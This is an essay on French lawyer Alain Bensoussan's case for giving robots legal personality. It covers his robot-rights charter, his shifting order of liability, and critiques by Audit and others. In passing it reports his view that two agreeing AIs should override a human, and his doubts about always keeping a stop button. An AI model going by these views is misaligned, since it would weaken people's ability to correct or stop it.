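# Alain Bensoussan's case for making robots legal persons

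## Who Alain Bensoussan is, and how French law treats a robot

Alain Bensoussan (born 1951) is a French lawyer who has practised in Paris since 1978 and specialises in computer law. Since January 2013 he has argued that the law should recognise autonomous robots as a new kind of legal person, the *personne robot* (robot person), alongside human beings and companies. A robot person would have a name, an identification number, its own capital and a legal representative. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status, the "electronic person", for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, but roboticists and lawyers opposed the idea.

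Bensoussan proposes giving robots legal personality (*personnalité juridique*), the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. French law grants it to human beings and certain organisations. It treats everything else as a thing, including robots, however well they learn or move about. If a delivery robot breaks someone's leg, the robot owes nothing, and any compensation has to come from a person or organisation responsible for it. Bensoussan thinks this arrangement will fail as robots begin to act in ways that nobody determined in advance.

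### A computer lawyer turns to robots

Bensoussan studied law and economics, with an option in econometrics. According to *Maître Alain Bensoussan Code informatique, fichiers et libertés* (Courleux, 2015), he later founded an advanced technology law firm and then Lexing, an international network of technology lawyers. By early 2015, Lexing had 22 member firms in 22 countries.

Bensoussan turned to robots later. His firm's biography of him dates its robot-law department to 2012, but Le Monde du Droit was still reporting it as new in June 2013, in *Alain Bensoussan-AVOCATS innove en créant le nouveau département Droit des robots* (2013). According to that announcement, the department was meant to work out the basis of a new law that would give robots a personality and a legal identity, so the firm favoured legal personality for robots from the start. Bensoussan had begun a legal column in the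 magazine Planète Robots in January 2013, with a first instalment on whether robots have a personality.

In January 2014 the firm founded the Association du droit des robots to call for a legal framework specific to robotics. Courleux describes it as a place where academics, judges and lawyers from companies and trade bodies could work together. The Association du droit des robots (2015) planned five meetings for its second year: one in January to settle the programme and organise committees, then one each on robot personality, the driverless car, drones and insurance. A publisher's biography that lists Bensoussan's books up to 2024 still describes him as the association's president.

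Alain Bensoussan wrote his two main books on robots and the law with his son and colleague Jérémy Bensoussan, a lawyer and engineer. *Droit des robots* (2015) has 149 pages and includes the charter of robot rights that Alain had drafted. *IA, robots et droit* (2019) has 631 pages and covers the law branch by branch, from contract and insurance to criminal law and "neurolaw". It also compares 21 ethics charters and codes of conduct. According to the summary in its library record, classing robots as movable property is less and less apt, and the law will have to adapt once robots have real freedom. *Algorithmes et droit* followed in 2023, and a book on ChatGPT in legal work in 2024.

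Bensoussan has several ties to the robot industry. Both books carry prefaces by Bruno Maisonnier, founder of the French robot maker Aldebaran Robotics, and by Olivier Guilhem, who was its legal director. The firm advises robot businesses. In Le Monde du Droit's *Alain Bensoussan Avocats* (2015), it describes its work on plans to bring a humanoid robot to market, without naming the client. Bensoussan is also publication director of the magazine Planète Robots, whose publisher, Lexing Éditions, shares its name with his network. He is open about these ties, and they don't count against his argument, but they do mean that the magazine's account of him needs checking.

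### Whether he was the first

In Planète Robots' *Il est temps de doter les robots d'une raison d'être* (2020), the interviewer tells Bensoussan that he was the first to propose a legal personality for robots. Bensoussan does not dispute this and dates his proposal to 2013, but the question of whether robots should have legal personality is decades older.

In 1981, Sam Lehman-Wilzig's *Frankenstein unbound. Towards a legal definition of artificial intelligence* sorted the harm that intelligent machines might do into four categories, paying particular attention to crimes by humanoids. The American law professor Lawrence Solum addressed legal personality directly in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He imagined a program that becomes a trustee, the legal person who manages property for someone else's benefit. At first the program only helps a human trustee with investments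 and payments. Then, because it invests better than people do, those who set up trusts start ordering the trustee to follow its advice. Eventually someone sets up a trust without a human trustee, to save the fee or avoid embezzlement.

Solum also asked how such a trustee could answer for its mistakes, since a program cannot compensate the trust or be punished. Bensoussan's robot capital is an attempt to solve the same problem. But Solum was not campaigning for machines to become legal persons. He called the question "only theoretical", because no program of the time had the capacities that would make a court take it seriously, and he used it mainly to test ideas about whether machines can think. He credited Christopher Stone with raising the matter of computers earlier, in a footnote to a 1972 essay on whether trees should be able to sue.

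Bensoussan also had closer predecessors. The French legal scholar Danièle Bourcier asked in 2001 whether a "virtual person" was emerging as a legal entity. *Issues of privacy and electronic personhood in robotics* (Gunther, Loffler and colleagues, 2012) appeared a year before Bensoussan's first column. A European robotics project published its suggestion for a green paper on robot law on 31 December 2012, and Bensoussan cites it in his column *Et si les robots recevaient une personnalité morale ?* (2015). He added a campaign to change the law, with a regular column, an association and a draft charter.

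### Persons and things

French law recognizes two kinds of person: natural persons, who are human beings, and corporate persons (*personnes morales*), which are bodies such as companies, associations and trade unions. The law gives these bodies legal personality so that each can act as a unit. A company can own property, hold a bank account, sue and be sued, and obtain damages for harm to its reputation. Its money and debts belong to it, not to its shareholders. In *Interview d'Alain Bensoussan, Avocat spécialiste du droit numérique* (Auvray, 2017), Bensoussan traced this arrangement to the nineteenth century, when investors needed a way to pool capital in something distinct from each of them.

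Humans and companies don't have the same rights as legal persons. Bensoussan calls the legal personality of humans "general" and that of companies "particular" (Jost 2016, in *Intelligence artificielle*). Solum makes the same point about American law, where a person in the technical sense is a subject of rights and duties, and those rights and duties depend on who holds them. He adds that corporations have human directors and chief executives, a fact that matters for robots.

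French law treats whatever is not a person as a thing. Even animals, which the Civil Code has described since 2015 as living beings capable of feeling, remain under the rules for property. In his 2015 column, Bensoussan argues that a robot cannot have the legal status of a human, but that the law should not class it as a thing or an animal either. For now, a robot is movable property, and it cannot own anything or sign a contract. It also cannot be an author. Bensoussan explained to Jost that copyright protects only original work, meaning work that expresses its author's personality, so a text that a robot produces on its own gets no protection.

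The law classes robots as things, but it also sorts them by what they do and who buys them. When Bensoussan's firm advised on the humanoid robot, a machine he would like to see as a future subject of law, it studied whether the 2009 European toy safety directive applied. The answer depended on how the seller marketed the robot and what buyers would do with it. If the robot was sold to the general public, the firm thought it was probably a toy, because the European Commission reads the directive in a way that favours consumers.

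A white paper that the firm wrote with Renaud Champion, a robotics investor, applies the same method to industrial and service robots. Symop, the French trade body for machine makers, commissioned the paper, and hearings for it ran from late 2015 into 2016. An industrial or service robot counts as a machine, or a part-finished machine, under the European machinery directive. It is also radio equipment if it has a built-in wireless component. Customs officers classify it under chapter 84 of the tariff, with other machinery. Criminal law can treat it as a weapon if someone uses it to kill, wound or threaten. These labels overlap, and the duties that come with them (technical files, safety checks, export licences) all fall on the people who make, sell or use the robot.

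### Who answers for the damage today

Under the oldest route to compensation, the victim has to show that somebody was at fault in designing, programming, installing or using the robot, and that this fault caused the harm. This can be hard to prove with a complex machine. French law also has two regimes that don't require proof of fault.

One is liability for things. Whoever has the use, direction and control of a thing is its guardian (*gardien*) and is liable for the damage it does. The law presumes that the owner is the guardian. The formula comes from the *Franck* judgment of 1941, in which France's highest civil court held that the owner of a stolen car was no longer its guardian when the thief killed a man with it, because the owner had lost its use, direction and control. The rule covers all things, moving or still, dangerous or harmless. According to the white paper, it also covers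 robots, and the user can be the guardian even when control runs through a computer program.

The other is product liability, which France adopted from a 1985 European directive. A producer is liable for damage caused by a defect, even without proof of fault, and a product is defective if it does not offer the safety that people can legitimately expect. In a 1998 ministerial answer, the French government accepted that the regime could apply to software, but only where the software directly caused harm to people or property, which it considered a marginal case. The firm cautiously advised that the whole humanoid robot fell under product liability unless the software could effectively be separated out. The 2024 European directive removes that exception for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, because it counts software as a product.

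Both regimes are hard to apply to a robot that learns. It is odd to say that a user "controls" behaviour that the user neither chose nor could foresee, and a robot that learned bad behaviour in its owner's warehouse may have had no defect when it left the factory. The white paper therefore concludes that liability should move from producer to user as the robot learns. It also concludes that no existing regime settles precisely who is liable for an autonomous robot.

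This is a real difficulty, but a smaller one than talk of a legal void suggests. According to the same white paper, each regime can apply. A victim will often have both a guardian and a producer to pursue, and the hard part is deciding how the two should divide the compensation. Bensoussan has conceded much of this. In *Droit des robots*, his interview with the law review Recueil Dalloz, Bensoussan (2015) said that existing rules could handle most of the robots then in use. His example of a hard case was a road accident while a car is driving itself. He described robot personality as a concept of anticipation, for use sooner or later depending on technical progress.

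Employers are liable for the harm their employees do at work, but this rule cannot apply to a firm's robot at all, because the law treats the robot as a thing. According to the white paper, a robot is not a person, and its relation to its user is not legally one of subordination. Alexandra Bensamoun, then a professor of private law at Rennes, said at the hearings that liability for things would not be enough, and that liability for the acts of others would require the law to recognise the robot as an "other".

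The white paper's seven recommendations do not include legal personality for robots. They include black boxes to record what a robot did, compulsory insurance, certification, a national ethics committee and case-by-case legislation. Legal personality on the company model appears only in a chapter on the future, as one possible route. The recommendations came out of hearings with manufacturers, researchers and lawyers, so they are a poor guide to how strongly Bensoussan himself felt. But they provide for much of what he wants from robot personality, above all a way to trace what happened and a source of money for victims, through rules that treat robots as things.

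### New technology, new law

Bensoussan's proposal reflects a general view about law and technology that he has held since his early years in computing. In *IA*, he told Rozenfeld (2021) that he asks whether existing law can apply to a new technology, where it runs into trouble, and whether lawyers can resolve the trouble by extending the old rules. If they cannot, he argued, the technology is disruptive and needs a disruptive law (*droit de rupture*). He went further in the Dalloz interview, saying that when existing law is unprepared for a new technology, the technology drives the law's development.

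Bensoussan cites the history of computer law as evidence. In the 1980s French lawyers disputed whether copyright or patents should protect software, and whether a program belonged to the employee who wrote it or to the employer. A law of 3 July 1985 created special rules for software. Personal data and electronic commerce also got their own legislation, and Bensoussan observes that these laws turned out similar across the world. He bets that robot law will develop the same way, with a core of rules common to all robots and separate regimes for particular types, such as drones and driverless cars.

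This was a sound forecast that robots would get rules of their own. By 2016 several countries had special rules for drones, and some American states had allowed driverless cars on the road. The same reasoning is weaker as an argument for disruption. Bensoussan told Rozenfeld that American common law absorbs innovations through general principles and so has fewer disruptions, which suggests that the need for disruption depends on the legal system as well as the machine.

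Among his examples from French law, only the company became a new kind of person, which is what he wants for robots. The 1985 law put software under copyright, an existing category, with some adjustments. France's 1978 data protection law gave new rights to people and new duties to whoever handles their data. Neither law made the software or the data a holder of rights.

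## What a robot person would be, and the arguments for it

Bensoussan reserves the status of robot person for machines that make their own decisions and move about on their own. He told Rozenfeld that a robot is a shell with sensors and moving parts, run by an artificial intelligence. An ordinary machine is an automaton, which does the same thing whenever the conditions are the same, but a robot that learns does not. He argued that two self-driving cars from the same manufacturer will behave differently if one learned in Paris and the other in Mexico City.

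Bensoussan's account of the two halves varies, and only decision appears in every version. In a March 2017 column, he named mobility and decision, and argued that a machine with both needs an emergency stop (Bensoussan, 2017). A year earlier, he had told Jost that robots interact with their environment and make decisions. In Piveteau's *Relation Homme-Robot* (2020), he spoke of perceiving the environment and making decisions that nobody dictated.

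"Autonomous" can also mean very different things. In *Faut-il conférer la personnalité juridique aux (robots) androïdes ?*, finished in 2020, Pierre-Emmanuel Audit (2024) distinguishes four degrees of autonomy. A factory arm has the least, because it only carries out set tasks without help. A Mars rover that steers round obstacles its programmers anticipated has a little more, and a rover that remembers where it got stuck has more still. For the highest degree, Audit imagines a care robot that finds the taps dry, looks up shop opening hours and goes out to buy water for a dehydrated patient. He thinks the legal difficulty begins with learning. Bensoussan's example of the two cars puts the threshold in about the same place, but it doesn't give courts a test they could apply.

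A robot person would have an IP address as well as a name, number, capital and legal representative. In 2013 Bensoussan suggested modelling the number on the French social security number, which begins with 1 for men and 2 for women. Robots' numbers would begin with 3. A register would list the intelligent robots that work among the public and link each one to the person responsible for it. Companies acquire legal personality by registering in much the same way. The amount of capital would depend on the risks the robot posed.

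Bensoussan told Piveteau that robots should have a "singular" legal personality, alongside the "general" personality of humans and the "particular" personality of companies. It would rest on responsibility, traceability and dignity. The first two mainly serve people a robot might harm. Only dignity resembles a right held by the robot itself, and the charter limits it to the personal data the robot stores. A robot person would therefore have far fewer rights than a company or a human.

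### AI agents without a body

Most AI agents in use in 2026 are programs that carry out long tasks on computers, such as writing software or making purchases. They have no body, so they don't meet the strict definition, but Bensoussan's reasons for granting the status would also apply to them. He told Rozenfeld that he considered robots and artificial intelligence the same thing, and that true autonomy is intellectual, though mobility multiplies it. An agent that reads web pages and acts on them arguably perceives its environment and makes decisions, the only conditions he set in 2020.

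Bensoussan's reasoning extends to agents without bodies, but the register and capital he proposed suit machines that can be counted. He wants each robot person to be distinct from every other, and a body makes that fairly easy. It is much less clear what the law would register for a program, which can run as thousands of copies at once, some lasting only minutes. Giving each copy a number and capital would be absurd, and registering the underlying model instead would lump together work done for thousands of unrelated users.

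### From a question to a prediction

Bensoussan began with doubts. In his first column, in January 2013, he listed rights that a subject of law might have, including the rights to life, to vote and to work, and concluded that giving them to robots made no sense for the time being. He also found it hard to see how a robot could be liable. Criminal liability requires discernment and control over one's acts. For civil liability, he asked whether a robot could know it was acting unlawfully, or answer for damage except through its master, as a child does through its parents. He suggested exploring a tailor-made status, comparable to a company's.

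By the Dalloz interview of July 2015, Bensoussan was describing a new category between persons and things that would match the robot's capacities and social role. He was still careful, saying only that the foundation "could" lie in the robot's freedom. He later addressed his doubt about civil liability by dropping the need for fault, telling Rozenfeld that the robot would be liable whether or not anyone had done wrong.

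His forecasts also became firmer. In Planète Robots' *Les nouveaux droits de l'intelligence artificielle et de la robotique* (2019), he predicted that once learning had made robots free, the law would have to follow. In 2021 he told Rozenfeld that an equivalent of legal personality for robots was certain to arrive within ten years. But he added that legal personality, electronic personality and a new body of law were all more or less the same thing. They are not the same, because a country can pass laws about robots without making any robot a person.

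### Companies and rivers

Bensoussan's oldest argument is the comparison with companies. The law already gives legal personality to entities that are not human and have no emotions, to meet practical needs. Robots create practical needs of their own, so the law can create a legal person for them too.

This is right as a claim about what the law can do. Audit accepts that legal personality is a technique, and that lawmakers have used it for many things other than human beings. But the comparison doesn't show that they should use it for robots, which would take reasons specific to robots. Bensoussan conceded in the Dalloz interview that the reasons for the two kinds of person need not match, because the stakes are so different.

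Companies also differ from robots in how they act. Frédéric Rouvière (2018), in *Le robot-personne ou Frankenstein revisité*, points out that a human being always speaks for a fictional person. Bensoussan answers that the robot would have a legal representative. Audit replies that a victim would then have to deal with a human, just as if the robot had no legal personality, and asks what the victim would gain. He also fears that the robot's separate capital would limit compensation.

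Bensoussan's other precedent is rivers. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, and in March that year an Indian high court ruled that a river could hold fundamental rights as a living person. Bensoussan told Planète Robots in 2020 that if rivers can have rights, it is hard to see how robots could have fewer. He admitted that he was struggling to convince people with this argument.

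Rivers, however, got their status for a different reason. Audit argues that lawmakers make a river or a Hindu idol a person to honour what a people believes about it, and not mainly for convenience. The closest parallel in Bensoussan's texts comes from Japan, where some families held traditional funerals for their Aibo robot dogs and a priest addressed the spirit in the machine. Such beliefs might justify protecting an Aibo, much as a river's status protects the river from people. But a robot's legal status would mostly protect people from the robot, for example by giving a delivery robot capital to pay for someone's broken leg, and the beliefs don't justify that.

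### Decisional freedom

Bensoussan's main argument is about decisional freedom, a robot's ability to act in ways its programming did not fix in advance. It runs as follows:

1. A robot that learns acts in ways that its designer, maker and user did not settle beforehand.
2. To that extent it makes its own rules, within limits that people have set.
3. Whatever makes its own rules has some freedom, even if only a little.
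4. The law should match a robot's status to its capacities, including this freedom.
5. A robot with decisional freedom should therefore stop being a thing and become a new kind of person.

In the Dalloz interview, Bensoussan combined the second and third steps by calling such a robot "its own legislator". In the book he wrote with his son, as Audit summarises it, they argued that the freer the robot, the further the law should move from property rules towards rules closer to those for humans. The Bensoussans ruled out full equality with humans for the technology they could foresee up to 2020.

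Corval (2023), in *Les revendications de droits pour les robots*, says the Bensoussans' argument starts from unpredictability. Because nobody can fully predict what a robot will do, they attribute to it a degree of indeterminacy similar to the freedom of a human subject. Corval adds that their case relies heavily on predictions about what robots will become.

Audit accepts that robots can have this latitude and that it will grow, but he denies that it is a freedom the law should recognise. The latitude is functional, since people choose the robot's task and give it this latitude so that it will do the task better. His care robot can pick another shop, but it cannot form a project unrelated to its work. In support, Audit notes that the European Parliament described a robot's autonomy as purely technical in the same resolution that raised the idea of electronic persons.

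Audit holds that human freedom involves intentions, desires and projects, and exists for its own sake. A free agent can also give reasons for what it did. Audit argues that a robot running on an opaque learning algorithm cannot, so its behaviour is more something that happens to it than something it chooses. This part of his reply is weaker than the point about purposes, which does not depend on whether an agent can explain itself. People are often poor at explaining their own choices, and the language models of 2026 readily produce reasons for what they do, although those may not be the real ones.

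Audit also thinks that robots' behaviour fools us. In a BBC wildlife documentary, a group of monkeys adopted a robot monkey. When one of them dropped it and it stopped moving, they gathered round as if a young monkey had died. Audit thinks we would make the same mistake by giving rights to a machine that imitates free choice. He argues that political campaigns for recognition make sense for human groups because people suffer when others deny them recognition, whereas robots do not. He compares someone who campaigns for robots to a child who dresses a doll to keep it warm.

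Bensoussan had already answered critics in Planète Robots' *Reflexions sur la personne robot* (2018). He wrote that he wanted a legal category that fitted what robots could do, and he pointed to machines that paint in the style of Rembrandt, beat go champions and make investment decisions. He said he did not want to clone humans, make machines their equals or excuse manufacturers. This addresses the fear that robots will rank with humans, but not Audit's objection, because a machine that does a task better than people is still doing a task that people set.

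A simpler problem with the fourth step is that French law does not base legal personality on freedom. A company is a legal person although humans make its decisions, and a dog falls under property rules although it does many things its breeder never planned. Bensoussan therefore needs to explain why freedom should count for robots. In UP' Magazine's *Do we need a robot right?*, the law professor Didier Guével calls Bensoussan's proposal premature and finds it far odder to give assets and liability to a robot than to an animal, or even a plant.

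### Natural law and mistreatment

Bensoussan tried out the argument that robots have a right to legal personality whatever the statutes say in *Le droit naturel base de la personne robot ?* (Planète Robots, 2018). Natural law, in the tradition he invokes, consists of the rights that follow from what a being is. He argued that robots are a new species, free to decide and each distinct from the others, and that a new species has a right to sovereignty. He also turned to natural law for a practical reason. He expected states to find it hard to legislate together on robots, and natural-law thinkers had already helped build international law without a common legislature.

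Two years later Bensoussan added, in comments to Planète Robots, that the law will have to protect robots from mistreatment as artificial intelligence comes closer to human intelligence. He said natural law would supply the principles.

Serge Slama, in *Les robots-androïdes, de quels droits fondamentaux ?*, adds a question mark in brackets when he reports the natural-law idea, although he is open to rights for future androids. His doubt is reasonable. Bensoussan asserts that robots are free and unique, but being unique does not give a thing interests that others can harm. Audit points out that the case for animal rights starts from the fact that animals suffer, and he sees nothing comparable in robots.

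People react to robots as if the robots suffered. Videos of someone torturing Pleo, a small robot dinosaur, make viewers indignant, and Audit cites a Japanese study that found similar empathic brain responses to pain inflicted on a human hand and on a robotic one. These findings concern only the people watching. If cruelty to lifelike robots makes people crueller to each other, the criminal law can forbid it, and Audit argues that this would be enough. According to Corval, the American researcher Kate Darling also wants laws that restrict what people do to such robots, without making the robots persons.

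Bensoussan's appeal to natural law is also hard to reconcile with his comparison of robots to companies. Companies are legal persons because lawmakers found it useful, and lawmakers could decide otherwise. If robots had a natural right to personality, they would have it whether or not it was useful. Bensoussan sometimes makes both arguments in the same interview, but they support quite different kinds of status.

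### A published purpose and predictable rules

In 2020 Bensoussan extended the comparison with companies. Under France's Pacte law of May 2019, a company may adopt a *raison d'être*, a statement of the principles it means to spend resources on. The supermarket chain Carrefour, for example, undertakes to lead the "food transition" for everyone. Bensoussan told Planète Robots that a robot person should resemble a corporate person and that, since corporate persons may declare a purpose beyond profit, robots should have one too. The designer, or the organisation using the robot, would write this purpose as an ethical charter, build it into the source code and publish it.

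A public statement of what a robot is for could be useful, but it does not require the robot to be a person. A company adopts its purpose through its own decision-making bodies, whereas a robot's designer or user writes its purpose and has to make it comply. The law could impose that duty today. Writing the purpose into the code would not guarantee much in a robot that learns. The more firmly the code fixes what the robot does, the less freedom to decide it has to justify legal personhood.

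Bensoussan has also been unclear about what the purpose would contain. Two months later he told Piveteau that a robot's *raison d'être* was the code that lets it make decisions, which is not the same as a published list of values. One of his examples for Planète Robots was that self-learning algorithms should not make decisions about individuals unless a human can intervene. Yet in 2021 he told Rozenfeld that when two artificial intelligences agree, their decision should prevail over a human's, and that a human should have the last word only if they disagree.

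The remaining argument is that the law should create a dedicated status for robots to make its rules predictable. Robots will fit into work and home life more easily if everyone knows in advance how to identify them, trace what they did and compensate victims. Audit shares this aim but argues that making every owner liable without fault would be just as predictable. He also doubts that personality would reassure anyone, since people might conclude that they could have to answer to a robot. Among other measures, he proposes a register of autonomous robots and their owners, modelled on ship registration, which would allow robots to be identified and traced while they remain things in law.

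### The charge of legal monstrosity

Other French scholars thought the proposal was harmful as well as unnecessary. In a 2018 article, Grégoire Loiseau called legal personality for robots a "legal monstrosity" (*monstruosité juridique*). As Rouvière summarises the article, Loiseau argued that treating a robot as both a person and a thing is a contradiction, even if the personality is purely technical. He thought that product liability and liability for things already covered damage caused by robots. He believed the real aim was ideological, to bring robots into a form of humanity in line with transhumanism, the movement to enhance humans through technology. In his view, this would create a new hierarchy of persons, ranked by how technically advanced they were.

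The charge of contradiction has some force against Bensoussan's version. His order of liability in the Dalloz interview includes the robot's owner, so a robot person would be somebody's property. People own shares in companies, but nobody owns the company itself the way someone owns a robot. The claim about ideology is harder to assess, because Bensoussan also has practical aims, above all compensation.

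Rouvière largely sides with Loiseau and calls the robot person a modern Frankenstein's monster. He adds that legal categories tend to create what they declare, which he calls the ontological effects of law. Everyone can see that an idol or a river has no will, so they understand that its legal personality is a fiction. But a robot imitates human actions, so people may take its personality as fact. Once robots are legal persons, lawyers can build further analogies on that status. Rouvière imagines robots claiming a right to moderate wear, careful maintenance and a reasonable lifespan.

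This is a slippery-slope argument, and Rouvière offers no evidence that rights spread in this way. But Bensoussan's own columns lend it some support. In July 2018 he presented the status as a legal category that implied no equality with humans. In the magazine's next issue he wrote about a new species, its right to sovereignty and a future of "technological slavery". If the idea's leading advocate moved so quickly from proposing a legal technique to making a claim about what robots are, others could too.

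### If a machine became conscious

Audit rejects legal personality for machines only for now, and would make it depend on whether a machine had become aware of itself. If our descendants agreed that one had, he thinks it would be difficult to refuse it personality. Otherwise the law would let people own, damage and destroy a being that can feel, suffer and hope, which he calls slavery.

Audit sketches two possible futures. In one, scientists map the human brain in full, engineers build a machine that works the same way, and people find it hard to deny that the machine is conscious. In the other, which he recognizes will make some readers smile, researchers discover that consciousness depends on something outside the workings of the brain that nobody can reproduce. Even the most lifelike machine would then be an elaborate puppet, with no claim to legal personality.

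According to Slama, the legal scholar Xavier Bioy holds that androids will never have the autonomy that would make them subjects of law. Slama objects that this is a moral or metaphysical assumption. He starts from the opposite assumption, that androids will some day govern themselves, and accepts that events could prove him wrong.

Audit was thinking of the next century. Software that gives much of the appearance of human thought arrived far sooner, but Audit requires consciousness, and the appearance of thought does not settle whether software is conscious. His concession also does not support Bensoussan's argument, which relies on what a robot does and how far others can predict it, because a robot could be thoroughly unpredictable and feel nothing. A conscious machine would have a claim not to be anyone's property, and a registration number, some capital and a legal representative would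 not satisfy that claim.

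## The charter of robot rights, and who pays when a robot does harm

*Charte des droits des robots* (Bensoussan, 2014) sets out the idea of a robot person in ten short articles. Bensoussan numbered this draft 0.3 and described it as "in the making". By September 2015 he had reached version 5.0 (Bensoussan, 2015). Both are private drafts with no legal force, and most of their wording is identical. They differ mainly in article 6, on who must pay when a robot does harm.

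### The ten articles

In 2014, Article 1 defined a robot as an intelligent machine that makes decisions beyond automatic responses, moves about on its own in public or private places, and acts in concert with people. In 2015, Bensoussan wrote of artificial intelligence and autonomous decisions, and the robot only had to be able to move on its own. Both definitions exclude programs without a body, but in his March 2017 column Bensoussan wanted a civil register for software robots as well as physical ones.

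In the 2014 version of Article 2, the robot is a legal person "with rights and duties". The 2015 version drops those words and makes the robot an artificial being with a "particular" legal personality, the word Bensoussan uses for companies. Both versions list a name, number, capital and legal representative for the robot, and the 2015 version adds that the representative may be a human or a company. Neither version specifies who would keep the register of numbers, how much capital a robot needs or who provides it.

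Article 3 applies French data protection law to the personal data a robot stores, and limits the robot's right to digital dignity to those data.

Article 4 covers anyone who designs or operates a robot, whether as a business or a hobby. In 2014 it committed these people to respecting the charter. In 2015 it also required them to build the charter's principles into their robots and make the robots follow them. The added requirement makes sense for some of the articles, since a robot can record what it does and stop when told to, but a robot can't do much about the others, such as the duty to have a solvent insurer.

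Article 5, on traceability, requires people to keep a robot's manufacturing records, for both hardware and software, in a readable form while the robot is in use and for five years afterwards. They must also keep a record of each operation for one month, so that investigators can reconstruct an accident.

Article 7 requires everyone liable under article 6 to keep an inventory of incidents they know about that could have serious human or economic consequences. Bensoussan called this article "transparency", but nobody has to show the inventory to anyone. The duty was better assigned in 2015 than in 2014, because article 6 replaced the people who had funded the robot's capital with the makers of its components. The funders might never see the robot, while component makers are better placed to notice the same fault in many robots.

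The remaining articles require robots to have insurance with a company known to be solvent (article 8) and safety systems that allow an emergency stop (article 9), and bar robot users from breaking the law, by act or by omission (article 10). Article 10 adds nothing, because robot users must already obey the law. Bensoussan later became less sure about article 9. In 2017 he still insisted on a stop button, or a command by phone or voice, so that people could take back control at any moment. In 2020 he told Piveteau that there were real questions about whether to fit a red button and whether humans would always be able to disconnect a robot.

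### One right and many duties

The charter of robot rights gives robots very few rights, and none to make decisions. Articles 4, 5, 6, 7 and 10 impose duties on people. Articles 8 and 9 are phrased as duties of the robot, but only people can buy insurance or install a stop button. Audit finds just one right for robots, the right to digital dignity, and calls it very strange. He is surprised that the Bensoussans base legal personality on a robot's freedom to decide but draw no practical consequence from it.

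Audit's count is slightly low, because a robot with capital in its own name can presumably own that capital, and owning property is a right. But digital dignity, the robot's only express right, may not belong to the robot. Personal data are by definition about human beings, so a rule that protects the data inside a care robot protects the patient. In 2017 Bensoussan redefined digital dignity as a ban on using artificial intelligence to violate *human* dignity, which makes it a right of people.

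The charter is more useful as a list of safety rules, most of which could apply to robots now without making them legal persons. The traceability rule is the most original and needs the most work. One month is a short time to keep records, because a victim may still be in hospital when it ends, and article 5 does not oblige anyone to save the records after an accident. The records may also fail to explain learned behaviour. If a robot picked up a bad habit in spring and hurt someone in autumn, a month of records would show the habit but not its origin. Audit quotes the roboticist Raja Chatila's warning that learning makes a system's decisions harder to trace.

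Longer records would help victims, but they would also reveal more about the people who live with the robot. Bensoussan recognised this in 2017, when he compared the records to an aircraft's black box. Tracing the robot's actions means tracing its user's too. He wanted a balance between safety and anonymity but did not say where it should lie.

### A changing order of liability

Article 6 presumes the user liable for what the robot does, unless there is proof to the contrary. It then lists who answers for the damage, in order. Bensoussan has changed his mind about that order several times:

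| Date | Where | Who answers for the damage, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Bensoussan, charter 0.3 | User; funders of the robot's capital; owner; designer of the intelligent systems |
| July 2015 | Bensoussan, Dalloz interview | AI supplier; user; owner, if someone else |
| September 2015 | Bensoussan, charter 5.0 | User; maker of the AI platform; makers of the components; owner |
| June 2021 | Rozenfeld, interview | The robot itself, through its own insurance |

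Neither version of the charter lists the robot among those who pay. This is odd, because article 2 gives the robot capital, and article 6 refers to "the liability of robots" but then names only people and companies.

Bensoussan called the arrangement "cascade liability" in his Planète Robots column in early 2015. He made the AI designer liable first, because of its role in developing the robot, followed by the manufacturer, owner or user. He said the user might come before the owner because users interact with a robot that learns and, to some extent, educate it. They can therefore change how it behaves, unlike an owner who never goes near it.

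That is a reasonable argument for putting users ahead of owners, but not for putting them ahead of the AI supplier. In the Dalloz interview, published on 30 July 2015, Bensoussan still put the supplier first, with the manufacturer remaining liable for safety defects. But a copy of the *Charte des droits des robots* (2015) stamped 25 August has the user first again. So he endorsed two different orders within four weeks, and the charter contains no reasons for the order it uses.

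Article 6 is also unclear about how the cascade works. The user can escape liability by proving "the contrary", which could mean proving that they were careful or that somebody else caused the accident. The next person in line might have to pay only when the user is not liable, or also when the user is liable but has no money. For a badly injured victim, whether someone else pays when the user can't could matter more than the order in which people are liable.

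In his March 2017 column, Bensoussan added the robot to the list of those who pay, proposing what he called a two-phase, asymmetric liability. The robot would in principle be liable to the victim, but a certified robot would only be presumed liable, except in cases of fraud. Presumably a certified robot could try to rebut the presumption, which would leave its victims worse off.

In 2020 he divided liability differently again, telling Piveteau that makers are responsible only for the code, and users for the training they give. His example was a self-driving car that comes with an instruction to drive the same route fifty times, after which it can park by itself. If the user skips the training and the car's records prove it, the user is liable. But if the code is sound, the user does all fifty runs, and the car still learns something dangerous, neither the maker nor the user has done anything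 wrong. This is the kind of accident that led Bensoussan to propose a new status for robots.

In 2021 Bensoussan addressed this gap, telling Rozenfeld that the robot should be liable without fault, as a company is liable in its own name, and that the robot's own insurance should compensate the victim. He agreed with her comparison to road accidents, especially those involving pedestrians. In April 2021, a French ordinance had just made the manufacturer criminally responsible for a car while it drives itself, although Bensoussan discussed the ordinance as a way of compensating victims. He considered it a sensible stopgap but arbitrary in the long run, because two cars from one manufacturer learn different things. He also thought it implicitly recognized robot personality, because if people can delegate driving to a car, the car is autonomous and ought to be responsible. If anything, the ordinance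 suggests the opposite, since lawmakers made a company responsible and continued to treat the car as a thing.

### An example

Suppose that a care company owns a robot and places it in the flat of a man who has trouble walking. The robot has €20,000 of capital, which a bank provided. Over several months it learns to finish the laundry sooner by leaving the basket on the shared landing. A neighbour trips over the basket at night and suffers €200,000 of harm. Suppose also that nobody was careless and that the robot had no defect in the legal sense.

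Under the 2014 charter, the neighbour claims the €200,000 from the user first. If the user is the patient, he is liable for a habit he neither taught the robot nor asked for. If he can rebut the presumption, the claim passes to the bank, then to the care company, then to the designer of the robot's intelligence. Even if a court could take the robot's €20,000 first, which article 6 does not provide for, people would still owe €180,000.

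In a July 2015 Dalloz interview, Bensoussan says the AI supplier is first in line to pay the €200,000, followed by the patient and the care company. He says the manufacturer owes nothing because it is liable only for safety defects.

The charter of September 2015 again makes the patient liable first, followed by the maker of the AI platform, the component makers and finally the care company. It no longer lists the bank.

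Under the approach in the 2021 interview, the robot owes the whole €200,000 although nobody was at fault. If its insurance covers that much, the neighbour receives all of it. If the policy has lapsed, the neighbour gets the robot's €20,000 and loses the other €180,000, unless the law still holds somebody else liable for what the robot can't pay.

**Audit's alternative.** The care company owes the €200,000 because it owns the robot, whoever was using it at the time. The company must have insurance, and the neighbour can identify the company through a register of robots. If it has no insurance or its policy doesn't cover the full amount, a compensation fund pays, so the robot needs no capital of its own.

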